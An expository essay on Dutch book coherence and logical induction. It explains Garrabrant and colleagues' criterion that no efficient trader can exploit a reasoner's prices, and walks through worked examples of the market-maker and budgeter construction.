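# Exploitability by efficient traders as a standard of coherence for bounded reasoners

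## Betting tests of belief and the demand for logical omniscience

Philosophers and statisticians have long tested beliefs by asking what would happen if someone bet on them. On this view, a person who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 should regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If that person's prices let a rival profit whatever the weather, the person's beliefs are flawed. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the classical version of the test in the 1920s and 1930s, and it is still the most famous argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

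The classical test counts every possible bet against the believer, including bets that nobody could find without an enormous calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard for reasoners with limited computing power. It counts only betting strategies that an algorithm can work out efficiently. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes to evaluate and train language models partly by how much a bettor could be guaranteed to win from their stated probabilities.

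### Prices and Dutch books

Take a claim A and a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. A reasoner's probability for A is the price at which the reasoner would as soon buy the ticket as sell it. The other party, the trader or bookmaker, chooses which tickets to trade, how many, and in which direction. (At a racetrack the bookmaker posts the odds. In this literature, as Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out, the bookmaker is the clever party who takes advantage of odds that someone else has posted.)

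Suppose a reasoner prices both A and not-A at 0.60. A trader sells the reasoner a ticket on each claim for a total of 1.20, where a ticket pays 1 if its claim is true. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.20 without needing an opinion about A. If both prices had been 0.45, the trader would have bought the pair for 0.90 and collected 1. Each pair of bets is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the reasoner's own prices that loses the reasoner money however things turn out. The origin of the name seems uncertain, though it was in print by 1955.

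Each price could be reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent together. The same fault can involve more than two tickets. Suppose a reasoner gives one candidate a 0.30 chance of winning an election, gives a rival 0.20, and prices "one of these two wins" at 0.60. The trader sells the reasoner the combined ticket for 0.60 and buys the two single tickets for 0.50. If either candidate wins, that candidate's ticket pays the trader what the trader owes on the combined ticket, so the trader keeps 0.10 whoever wins.

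Inferring beliefs from betting prices requires idealised assumptions. Hájek mentions a traveller who needs exactly a dollar for the bus and will accept terrible odds to get it, so the price they accept doesn't reflect their beliefs. The argument also needs a "package principle", that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth separately, but people can have good reasons to value a bundle differently. People can also decline to bet, though this objection matters less than it seems to if the loss is only a symptom of incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The reasoner in the first example values a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1.20 when it arrives as a pair of tickets, which is a mistake whether or not anyone offers a bet.

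### De Finetti's theorem

The result behind the test goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). Prices for finitely many events avoid a Dutch book if and only if they extend to a probability distribution, meaning that a total probability of 1 can be spread over the possible outcomes so that each event's probability equals its price. Prices that meet this condition are called coherent.

Some notation makes both halves of the proof short. Call the prices p₁, …, pₙ. Call each complete way things could turn out a world, and write wᵢ = 1 if event i happens in world w and wᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. A trader who buys bᵢ tickets on event i (a negative number means selling) makes a profit in world w of

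b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ).

A Dutch book is a choice of the b's that makes this sum positive in every world.

We first assume that the prices come from a probability distribution, and we average the trader's profit over all the worlds, weighting each world by its probability. The average of wᵢ is then pᵢ, so every bracket averages to zero, and so does the whole sum. The profit therefore can't be positive in every world, so no Dutch book exists.

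For the other direction, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, gives a geometric proof that it credits to de Finetti. A list of n prices is a point p in n-dimensional space, and each world is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent price lists are exactly the weighted mixtures of the world points, which form a solid region with the worlds at its corners. If p is incoherent, it lies outside this region. Let p* be the point of the region nearest to p, and suppose the trader buys the amounts b = p* − p. No corner can lie on p's side of the hyperplane through p* perpendicular to b, because a small step from p* towards such a corner would land closer to p, and p* is already the closest point. The trader's profit in every world is therefore at least the squared length of b.

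If A and not-A are both priced at 0.60, p is (0.6, 0.6) and the only worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The region is the line segment joining them, and its nearest point to p is (0.5, 0.5), so the gap is (−0.1, −0.1). Following the recipe, the trader sells a tenth of each ticket for a sure profit of 0.02. Selling one whole ticket of each gives the 0.20 from before.

People often leave out the half of the Dutch book theorem that says coherent prices are safe, but the argument for coherence depends on it. Hájek points out that anyone who violates a principle will eventually die, but this is no reason to adopt the principle, since those who follow it die too. Likewise, the threat of a Dutch book is a reason to be coherent only because coherent reasoners can avoid one. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that they can.

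### Which worlds go on the list

The proof depends on a list of worlds, which the theorem doesn't supply. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states the theorem for any set of worlds and shows that the choice of set determines which prices are coherent. Suppose someone sets prices for three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". If this person hasn't yet noticed what C means, there are eight worlds, one for each way of marking the three sentences true or false, and any prices between 0 and 1 are coherent, even if C is priced below A. Once the person sees that C is "A or B", four of the worlds drop out, and the price of C must be at least as high as the price of A and the price of B, and no higher than their sum. If the person then learns that A and B can't both be true, another world drops out, and the price of C must equal that sum.

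The usual presentation skips all this and starts with a list of exactly the logically possible worlds. This is where the theorem assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. The assumption is harmless for a problem about twenty coin tosses, since anyone can see how the possible results relate to one another, but it is not harmless in mathematics.

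To show how severe the demand for logical omniscience is, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim D that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If D is true, then 1+1=2 implies D, because a true claim follows from anything. The laws of probability say that when one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of D as of 1+1=2. If D is false, the same rule forces its probability down to 0. Coherence thus requires the reasoner to be certain whether the digit is a 7 before anyone has calculated it.

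Most people who haven't done the calculation would price D at 0.10, and would do the same for each of the other nine values. These prices add up to 1, so they are coherent over a list of ten worlds, one for each value the digit might have. But only one of those worlds is logically possible. A trader who has computed the digit can buy the ticket on the right value for 0.10 and collect 1, and that single purchase is a Dutch book by the classical definition.

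Two kinds of uncertainty have been confused here, and Garrabrant and colleagues separate them with the example of a computer whose program is known. Someone watching the output wire may be unsure what it will show because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. This is uncertainty about the world, and thinking can't remove it; someone has to look at the coin. Or they may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and they haven't worked that out. This is uncertainty about what a known computation outputs, usually called logical uncertainty, and thinking can remove it. Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but it can't represent uncertainty about the digit because it assumes that a coherent reasoner is already certain of the answer.

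The trouble extends beyond trivia about pi. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that a sensible first guess at the probability that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number around 10¹⁰⁰. Yet any particular N either is prime or isn't. Coherent probabilities give every provable statement probability 1, so a reasoner who has them can learn nothing from a proof, but mathematicians plainly do learn from proofs. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues cited the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, as a conjecture that students of mathematics were unsure of despite a good deal of evidence for it. The hypothesis is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so any price strictly between 0 and 1 is incoherent. A mathematician who gave it a probability of 0.95 that year was therefore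 open to a Dutch book by the classical test, though it's hard to see what they had done wrong.

The test also perversely favors unjustified certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who must post odds on a claim that they know to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 is certain to be incoherent, while a price of 0 or 1 might be right. For the digit of pi, someone who picks a value at random and claims to be certain of it has a one in ten chance of passing, while someone who assigns 0.10 to each of the ten values has no chance. Considering the size of the loss, rather than only whether there is one, doesn't help much, because for a single digit it only measures how far the guess was from the answer.

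### The bookmaker who knows more logic

Hájek acknowledges that the classical argument concerns an ideal of rationality for logically omniscient agents, and that the flaw it exposes is supposed to be one the agent could in principle detect by reasoning alone. Pettigrew agrees that logical omniscience is required of ideal agents, who have no limits on computation or memory, but he wants a weaker norm for everyone else. One can accept this and still find the ideal useless for judging real agents. Even a good program with plenty of time falls short of it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, there is no general procedure for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth.

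An old objection goes further and holds that the ideal was never a test of rationality. Suppose one bookmaker peeks at a coin before betting on how it landed, and another computes the 87,653rd digit of pi before betting on its value. Both take the bettor's money because they know something the bettor doesn't. Nobody thinks that losing to the first bookmaker shows irrationality, and the classical test doesn't count it as irrational, because those bets would have lost had the coin landed the other way and so don't form a Dutch book. The second bookmaker's bets do form one, but only because the digit is the same in every possible world. Presentations of the Dutch book argument usually stipulate that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor about contingent matters (facts that could have been otherwise), but they put no such limit on the bookmaker's logical knowledge.

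A defender can answer that only the existence of the losing bets matters, not what the bookmaker knows. Hájek remarks that even a bumbling idiot could offer them by accident. This answer seems right for the reasoner who assigns 0.60 to both A and not-A, and who could find the fault with a minute's thought. It is much less convincing for the digit, where the loss is "sure" only given a calculation that the bettor hasn't made. Hájek himself grants that some sure losses involve no irrationality. It was once reasonable to doubt that water is H₂O, although a bet against it could not have won in any possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "sure" meant foreseeable, a reasoner could break the probability axioms without facing a sure loss. That definition would also need to specify who must be able to foresee the loss.

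Calculating isn't always sensible, either. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, reprinted from 1967), Hacking takes up the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge that a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950, and both he and Hacking suggested ways of weakening coherence to suit limited reasoners.

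The betting test is easy to weaken too far. If the only bookmakers who count are those who have noticed no more logic than the reasoner, then someone who has never considered what "A or B" means can price it below A and still pass. So can someone who prices both A and not-A at 0.60 without noticing that one is the negation of the other. If every bookmaker counts, a price of 0.10 on a digit of pi that the reasoner has not computed is as incoherent as the pair at 0.60. A test that rules out the pair but allows the price on the digit must include some bookmakers who know more logic than the reasoner and exclude others, which leaves the question of which ones should count.

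## The logical induction criterion, defined

Garrabrant and colleagues count only bookmakers whose bets an algorithm can write down in a reasonable amount of time. They also replace the single set of bets that guarantees a loss with betting that continues forever. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the field's problems, summarizes the resulting condition as the requirement that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. Nearly every term in this requirement needs a definition. Even "profit" does, because many of the sentences traders bet on will never be proved or disproved, so those bets will never be settled.

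### Prices, announcements and plausible worlds

The reasoner being tested assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), and revises them daily. A pricing gives each sentence a rational number between 0 and 1, and a market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, …, one for each day. Pₙ(A) is the reasoner's probability for the sentence A on day n. As before, it is also the price at which anyone may buy or sell a ticket on A, here called a share.

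Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column a day. This separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but they would have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even. Only the number in the cell counts as the reasoner's belief that day, even if more thought would have led to a different number.

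Logical knowledge comes from a deductive process, a computable procedure that keeps a finite list Dₙ of announced sentences and only adds to it. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The formal definition requires only a growing list, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is a "rather barren" notion of deduction. A good reasoner is supposed to give high prices to sentences long before they appear on the list.

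The test uses only worlds that are plausible given the announcements. A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language. It may be contradictory, because a limited reasoner can't immediately tell which assignments contain a contradiction. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the logical connectives, so that "not A" is true exactly when A is false, "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are, and likewise for the other connectives.

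Respecting the connectives is a much weaker condition than being logically possible. A sentence such as "1+1=2", or one that begins "there is a number x such that", isn't built from shorter sentences using "and", "or" and "not", so a plausible world can give it either value until the announcements exclude one. On the first day, 1+1=2 may well be false in some plausible world. Pettigrew's point was that the choice of worlds determines which prices are coherent. Here the list of worlds starts far too long and shrinks as proofs come in. For any finite set of sentences, a reasoner can check mechanically, as with a truth table, which combinations of values are still plausible, but no limited reasoner can tell in general which worlds will never be excluded. Garrabrant and colleagues mostly study processes whose announcements eventually exclude every world that contradicts the chosen axioms, and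 no others.

### Orders and traders

An order is a list of shares to buy and sell. Suppose a trader buys three shares of A at 0.40 and sells two shares of B at 0.30. The purchase costs 1.20 and the sale brings in 0.60, so the trader is 0.60 out of pocket. Garrabrant and colleagues record the whole transaction as

−0.60 + 3A − 2B.

The number at the front is the cash term. The trade's value in a given world is the total after replacing each true sentence with 1 and each false one with 0. The trade is worth 2.40 if A is true and B is false, and the trader loses 2.60 if A is false and B is true. Substituting the market prices instead always gives a total of zero, so the reasoner considers each trade fair when it takes place, just as with each bet in a Dutch book.

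The paper also gives an order that depends more on the trader's own opinions. This trader knows some arithmetic and thinks the market is too confident in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). The trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 0.90, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 0.05, and sells one share of the conjecture at 0.98, for a net cost of 2.47. If 1+1 is 2, the trade nets 1.53 in worlds where the conjecture is false and 0.53 where it is true.

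A trading strategy for day n is an order in which the numbers of shares are formulas rather than fixed amounts. It has the form

T = c + x₁A₁ + … + xₖAₖ, with c = −(x₁Pₙ(A₁) + … + xₖPₙ(Aₖ)),

where c is again the cash term and each x is a formula in the market's prices up to and including day n. Only a few operations can appear in these formulas: addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a protected kind of division, 1/max(1, x), whose denominator never falls below 1. The formula max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)), for example, tells the trader to buy as many shares as the amount by which A's price on day 6 exceeded B's price on day 7. If those prices were 0.50 and 0.20, the trader buys 0.30 of a share.

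A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. The trader is efficiently computable if some algorithm, given the day's number n, writes out that day's strategy in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. With a bound of n², the algorithm can take up to a million steps on day 1,000. A trader that needed 2ⁿ steps would not qualify, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial. Each trader can have a different polynomial, of any degree.

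The time limit applies to writing the formula, not to computing the prices in it. The algorithm writes each price as a variable, and the market supplies the value. So an efficient trader can respond to today's prices even if the reasoner needed far more than polynomial time to compute them.

### Why orders must depend continuously on prices

All the operations on the list are continuous, so a small change in a price changes the order only slightly. Garrabrant and colleagues impose this restriction because some sentences refer to their own price. Using Gödel's methods, one can write a sentence in the language of arithmetic that is equivalent to "I am true if and only if my market price on day n is below 50 cents".

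If the reasoner posts 0.49, the sentence is true, a share is worth 1, and a buyer gains 0.51. If the reasoner posts 0.50, the sentence is false, and a seller keeps the 0.50. A trader who could buy at any price below 0.50 and sell at 0.50 or above would gain at least 0.50 whatever price the reasoner posted. There is a sentence of this kind for every day, so the trader could bet on one and wait for the deductive process to settle it before betting on another. The trader would never have more than a dollar at risk, and the winnings would grow without limit. If the criterion allowed strategies like this, no prices could satisfy it.

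A continuous strategy can't jump from buying to selling at a single price. It might buy one share when the price is 0.49 or less, sell one when the price is 0.51 or more, and order 100 × (0.50 − price) shares in between, which comes to half a share at 0.495 and none at 0.50. If the reasoner posts exactly 0.50, this trader makes no trade, even though the sentence is false and its shares are worthless. More generally, if a continuous strategy buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another, it does neither at some price in between. The algorithm that produces unexploitable prices depends on finding such prices.

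Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as meaning that the trader sees prices only to a finite precision. A steeper formula, with 10,000 in place of 100, lets the trader respond to smaller price differences, but its trades still can't jump at a threshold. Traders therefore can't follow a rule such as "sell whenever the price is above 0.70", as real bookmakers can, and must use a sliding scale instead. For ordinary sentences, a steep slope does nearly everything that a threshold does. The concession seems fair, because a test that no reasoner could pass would have the same fault as the classical one.

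### Exploitation

A trader's net worth depends on the day and on the world used to value the shares. If T has traded up to day n, the net worth in world W is the sum, over every day i up to n and every sentence A, of

Tᵢ(A) × (W(A) − Pᵢ(A)).

Tᵢ(A) is the number of shares of A that the trader bought on day i (negative if the trader sold), W(A) is what each share is worth in W, and Pᵢ(A) is what it cost. This is the profit formula from de Finetti's theorem, added up over days. Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the total, and PC(Dₙ) for the set of worlds that are plausible on day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

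{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

is bounded below but not above.

On each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every world that the announcements have not yet excluded. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 0.50 every day, a trader buys one share of it every day, and the deductive process announces the sentence on day 10, having announced nothing earlier that settles it. On day 9 the trader has nine shares that cost 4.50 in total. They are worth 9 in some plausible worlds and nothing in others, so the trader's net worth is either +4.50 or −4.50. On day 10 the worlds where 1+1=2 is false are no longer plausible. The trader's net worth is now +5.00 in every plausible world, and it will be +50 on day 100 and +500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market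 because its net worth never falls below −4.50 in any plausible world and grows without limit.

If the process never settled the sentence, the figures would still climb for ever in the worlds where the sentence is true, but they would sink for ever in the worlds where it is false. Buying an unsettled sentence every day at 0.50 is therefore a growing gamble, and because its possible losses have no floor, it doesn't count against the market.

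A trader can make a guaranteed gain on shares that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as a dealer who pays a dollar on each share when the deductive process announces the sentence, but they point out that this picture leaves out such gains. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can neither prove nor refute either sentence on its own. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30, for 5 in all. The trader is down 5 in worlds where both sentences are false, up 5 where exactly one is true, and up 15 where both are true. Once the process announces "A or B", the worlds where both are false are ruled out, and the trader is up at least 5 in all the others, even though no announcement will ever pay out on either holding. If the market keeps offering the same prices, the trader can keep buying, and the guaranteed gain grows by 5 each time.

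In an abridged draft from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a sentence and its negation both stay priced at 0.40. A trader who buys one share of each every day spends 0.80 on a pair worth 1, and so gains 0.20 a day. Under the final definition this trader never has a net loss, because every plausible world makes either the sentence or its negation true.

Their third example shows a strategy with a price-dependent formula. It compares A with "not not A", which has the same truth value as A in every plausible world from the first day. On day 5 the strategy is

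(P₅(¬¬A) − P₅(A)) × (A − P₅(A)) + (P₅(A) − P₅(¬¬A)) × (¬¬A − P₅(¬¬A)).

If A costs $0.50 and "not not A" costs $0.60, the trader buys a tenth of a share of A for $0.05 and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for $0.06. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps $0.01. If A is the more expensive sentence, the trader sells A and buys "not not A" instead. The profit is the square of the price gap, because the gap sets both the number of shares traded and the profit per share.

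If the gap stays at 0.10 and the trader repeats this every day, its profits grow without limit. The paper doesn't cover a reasoner that slowly closes the gap, but the result follows from the definition. Suppose the gap on day n is 1/n. The daily profits are then 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which never total more than about 1.64, so this trader doesn't exploit the market. But a trader who multiplies each day's order by n makes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and those profits grow without limit. Because the definition doesn't cap the size of an order, a trader can make up for a shrinking gap by trading more when the trade carries no risk in any plausible world. The reasoner therefore has to close the gap faster than efficient traders can scale up their orders.

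### How exploitation differs from a Dutch book

A Dutch book is one set of bets at one set of prices. Suppose a reasoner prices both A and not-A at 0.60 on Monday and corrects the mistake on Tuesday. Monday's prices are open to a Dutch book, and a trader who sold a thousand shares of each that day made 200. But the trader's profit is limited to 200, so nobody has exploited the market. The same would be true if the reasoner made such mistakes every day for a century and then stopped. Exploitation always takes infinitely many trades. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kemeny and Lehman's proofs that coherent prices are safe from Dutch books cover only finite sets of bets.

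A measure of incoherence at a single moment needs a different limit to stay finite. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) caps the trader's total position at one share and measures the largest profit the trader can guarantee in every world. For the pair priced at 0.60 each, that profit is 0.10, which the trader makes by selling half a share of each.

Unlike the trader in a Dutch book, who can't lose, an exploiting trader can be behind for a long time, as the buyer of "1+1=2" was for nine days, provided that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. That amount can be a million dollars, and the trader doesn't need to know it. The buyer of "1+1=2" doesn't know when the announcement will come, but meets this condition because the announcement does come, and the buyer's possible losses then stop growing.

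The condition on gains is also different. A Dutch book makes money in every world. For a trader to exploit the market, there only has to be, for any amount, some day and some world plausible on that day in which the trader is ahead by that amount. That world doesn't have to be the true one, and the trader may never collect anything. Exploitation is therefore easier than it sounds, and even some perfectly coherent prices can be exploited.

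*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, an online post, proves a general result of this kind. Coin tosses give a simple instance. Suppose the language includes a sentence for each of infinitely many coin tosses, "toss 1 landed heads", "toss 2 landed heads" and so on, and the deductive process never outputs anything about them. The reasoner always prices them as independent tosses of a fair coin, so its prices are perfectly coherent. A trader puts a dollar on "toss 1 landed heads". The next day the trader sells those shares back at the same price and puts the dollar on "the first two tosses landed heads", then on the first three, and so on. On day n each share costs 1/2ⁿ, so the dollar buys 2ⁿ of them. The trader can never be down by more than a dollar. In the world where every toss landed heads, which the deductive process never rules out, the trader's net worth on day n is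 2ⁿ − 1. The trader therefore exploits the market by definition, because its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not.

Every fixed list of prices fails in this way, however good the prices are. Even the probabilities that a logical inductor converges to would fail if a reasoner posted them from the first day. The post concludes that the criterion is probably too strong. It analyses the criterion as a ban on arbitrage plus a separate ban on pricing any possibility too low, and the coin prices violate only the second. One proposed repair would count unbounded gains only if the set of worlds where they occur has positive probability. The fair-coin prices would then pass, since they give "all heads for ever" a probability of zero. Another would require the trader's worth to tend to infinity, not just reach ever higher peaks. The coin prices would still fail, because the trader's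 gain against them climbs steadily, and a commenter on the post sketched an argument that every other fixed list would still fail too.

The stricter version has some merit. A reasoner who gives zero probability to "all heads for ever" before seeing a single toss is arguably too sure that no simple rule governs the coin. Still, Garrabrant and colleagues are only roughly right to describe the criterion as a weakening of "no Dutch book", because the criterion allows some prices that are open to a Dutch book and rejects some that aren't.

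The two tests also rely on different knowledge. A Dutch book has to make money in every logically possible world, whether or not anyone has worked out which worlds those are. For exploitation, the trader's shares on day n are valued using only what the deductive process has announced by day n. The definition covers the 87,653rd digit of pi, though the paper doesn't apply it to that case. Suppose a trader has privately computed that the digit is a 7 and buys a share in that claim for 0.10. Until the announcements settle the digit, the purchase gains 0.90 in some plausible worlds and loses 0.10 in others, so the calculation doesn't count in the trader's favor. Afterwards the trader is ahead by 0.90. The classical test treats this purchase as a Dutch book, but one finite gain does not make the reasoner exploitable.

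If the reasoner kept pricing the right value at 0.10 after the announcement, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 0.90 each time, so the trader's total profit would grow without limit. The reasoner is therefore exploitable if it ignores a published proof forever, but not merely because it hasn't done the calculation yet. If a reasoner always prices both A and not-A at 0.60, a trader can profit from the first day without waiting for a proof. No plausible world makes both true, so selling one share of each gains 0.20 a day.

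### The criterion and the choice of polynomial time

The definition of exploitation does not limit the trader's computing power, but the logical induction criterion does. A market satisfies the criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

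Mispricing a single digit of pi can lose a reasoner only a finite amount, but a reasoner who prices a more remote digit each day could be exploited if traders had unlimited computing power. Suppose no efficient algorithm can do better than guessing at these digits, and the reasoner prices each of the ten possible values at 0.10. A trader with enough computing power could find the right value, buy one share, wait for the deductive process to confirm it, and then repeat this with another digit. The trader would make a profit of 0.90 on each digit while never risking more than 0.10, and so would exploit the market. The criterion doesn't count this strategy because no algorithm could produce it in polynomial time.

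Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework is "not wedded" to polynomial time, which they chose for its convenient closure properties. An algorithm that runs a polynomial-time procedure a polynomial number of times still takes polynomial time, so their proofs can build complicated traders out of simple ones without leaving the class. A bound of n² lacks this property, since running an n² procedure n² times takes n⁴ steps. They still allow such a bound, and expect it to give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and a more generous class to give smarter ones that run more slowly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, also says that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition".

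The trader class, the set of betting strategies the reasoner is tested against, can therefore be adjusted. Shrinking the class can only make the test easier, because prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits are also safe from every trader limited to n² steps, though the converse can fail. The deductive process can be adjusted too. If a market prices "1+1=2" at 0.50 forever and the process eventually outputs the sentence, the market loses an unlimited amount to a trader who buys it every day. If the process never settles the sentence, that trader's possible losses are unbounded, so the purchases do not count as exploitation.

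## Whether any reasoner can meet the criterion, and at what cost

No computer program can meet the classical standard in arithmetic, because coherent prices would separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the refutable sentences, and no program can separate them. Garrabrant and colleagues meet their weaker standard with an algorithm, though it is far too slow to use. The algorithm simulates a market in which every efficient trader takes part, and posts prices at which those traders together gain almost nothing.

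### Finding prices at which a trader gains nothing

The central idea is older than logical induction. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces it to a lemma of Levin's about tests of randomness, and credits Akimichi Takemura with the 2004 version for betting games. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe a game in which a forecaster prices one yes-or-no event each round and a sceptic bets at that price. Before the forecaster chooses a price p, the sceptic must announce a rule S(p) that gives the number of tickets to buy at each possible price, with negative numbers for selling. The rule must be continuous in p.

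If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster posts that price and no bet takes place. If S(p) is never zero, continuity implies that the sceptic would buy at every price or sell at every price. The forecaster then posts 1, the most a ticket can return, if the sceptic always buys, and 0 if the sceptic always sells. So the sceptic never gains, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The forecaster can find the price quickly by repeatedly halving an interval. It tries 0.50, then moves up to 0.75 if the sceptic would buy at 0.50 or down to 0.25 if the sceptic would sell, and so on. Ten steps locate the price to within about a thousandth.

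The rule must be continuous for the same reason that a trader's orders must be in logical induction. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) shows that a forecaster who can choose the price at random can also handle discontinuous rules. For a yes-or-no event, randomizing between two prices is enough.

Pricing many sentences at once is harder, because changing the price of one sentence can alter a trader's orders for all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube. Their map adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

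new price of A = max(0, min(1, price of A + shares of A ordered)).

Adding shares to prices works, though the paper admits that it is odd. At a fixed point no price moves, so any sentence the trader is still buying must already have a price of 1, and any it is still selling must already have a price of 0. Neither trade can make money in any world. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves a similar theorem for forecasts with many components.

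The exact fixed point may not consist of rational numbers, so the market maker, the part of the algorithm that sets prices, approximates it. It tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world. The trader's total gain through any day is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is always less than 1. This limit holds for every assignment of true and false, including contradictory ones, so the market maker doesn't have to check which assignments are logically consistent.

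The market does need to see the trader's strategy before it sets the price. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) makes the same point in a different model of a market. It uses the code of a trading rule to construct computable prices that defeat the rule, although computing them may not be efficient. Seeing only past orders isn't enough, because for every computable method of predicting the next order from them, there is a computable trader whose orders contradict the prediction every time.

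### From one trader to all of them

The criterion requires prices that none of infinitely many efficient traders can exploit. The algorithm lists these traders by going through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade. The list contains every efficient trader and no others. Trader k joins on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders on any given day.

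The algorithm then merges the traders into one, the trading firm, and sets prices against the firm. Simply adding up their orders would fail. If one trader gained a dollar a day and another lost a dollar a day, the firm would break even and the market maker would have no reason to change its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap each trader's losses with a routine called the budgeter. A trader with budget b stops for good once its losses have reached b in some plausible world. Until then, the budgeter multiplies each day's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

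1 / max(1, L/(b + V)),

where V is the trader's net worth so far in that world and L is what the new order would lose there. This shrinks any order that could lose more than the trader has left and leaves every other order alone.

Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will lose before it starts to win. The firm therefore includes a copy of every trader for every whole-number budget, and scales the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/2, and those of trader 2 have 1/4.

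A small case, which isn't in the paper, shows how this sets a price. Suppose trader 1 is an optimist about some sentence and buys 0.7 − p shares at price p, while trader 2 is a pessimist and buys 0.4 − p. With no other traders, the firm orders

½(0.7 − p) + ¼(0.4 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p

shares, which is zero at p = 0.60. At that price the optimist's weighted order is to buy 0.05 of a share and the pessimist's is to sell 0.05, so the firm has nothing at stake. The market maker doesn't have to hit 0.60 exactly. On day 1 it may let the firm gain up to 0.50, and any price at all would do. By day 10 the allowance is about 0.001, and the price has to lie between about 0.597 and 0.602.

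The algorithm learns by letting traders who are wrong go bankrupt. Suppose the two traders face a new sentence each day with the same opinions as before, and each sentence is announced as proved the next day. Ignoring the market maker's small allowance, the pessimist sells 0.2 of a share at 0.60 (before weighting) and loses 0.08 a day. After twelve days the copy with a budget of 1 has lost 0.96. The budgeter cuts its next order so that it can lose only the remaining 0.04, after which the copy can no longer trade. The pessimist has then lost half its weight, and the price that balances the remaining orders is 0.64. About twelve days later the copy with a budget of 2 also runs out of money, which raises the price to about 0.667. The price then continues to climb towards 0.70.

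No efficient trader can exploit these prices. Suppose trader k did. Its losses would always stay below some whole number b, so the budgeter would never interfere with the copy that has budget b, and missing the days before day k would cost that copy only a finite amount. This copy would therefore exploit the prices too. The other copies can lose the firm at most 2, because their budgets multiplied by their weights add up to no more than that. The firm's net worth would be at least 2^(−k−b) times the copy's, minus 2, and would have no upper limit. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below 1, so no such trader exists.

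The same inequality implies that the copy of trader k with budget b can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of 1, this limit is 6,144 dollars for the tenth trader on the list and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth.

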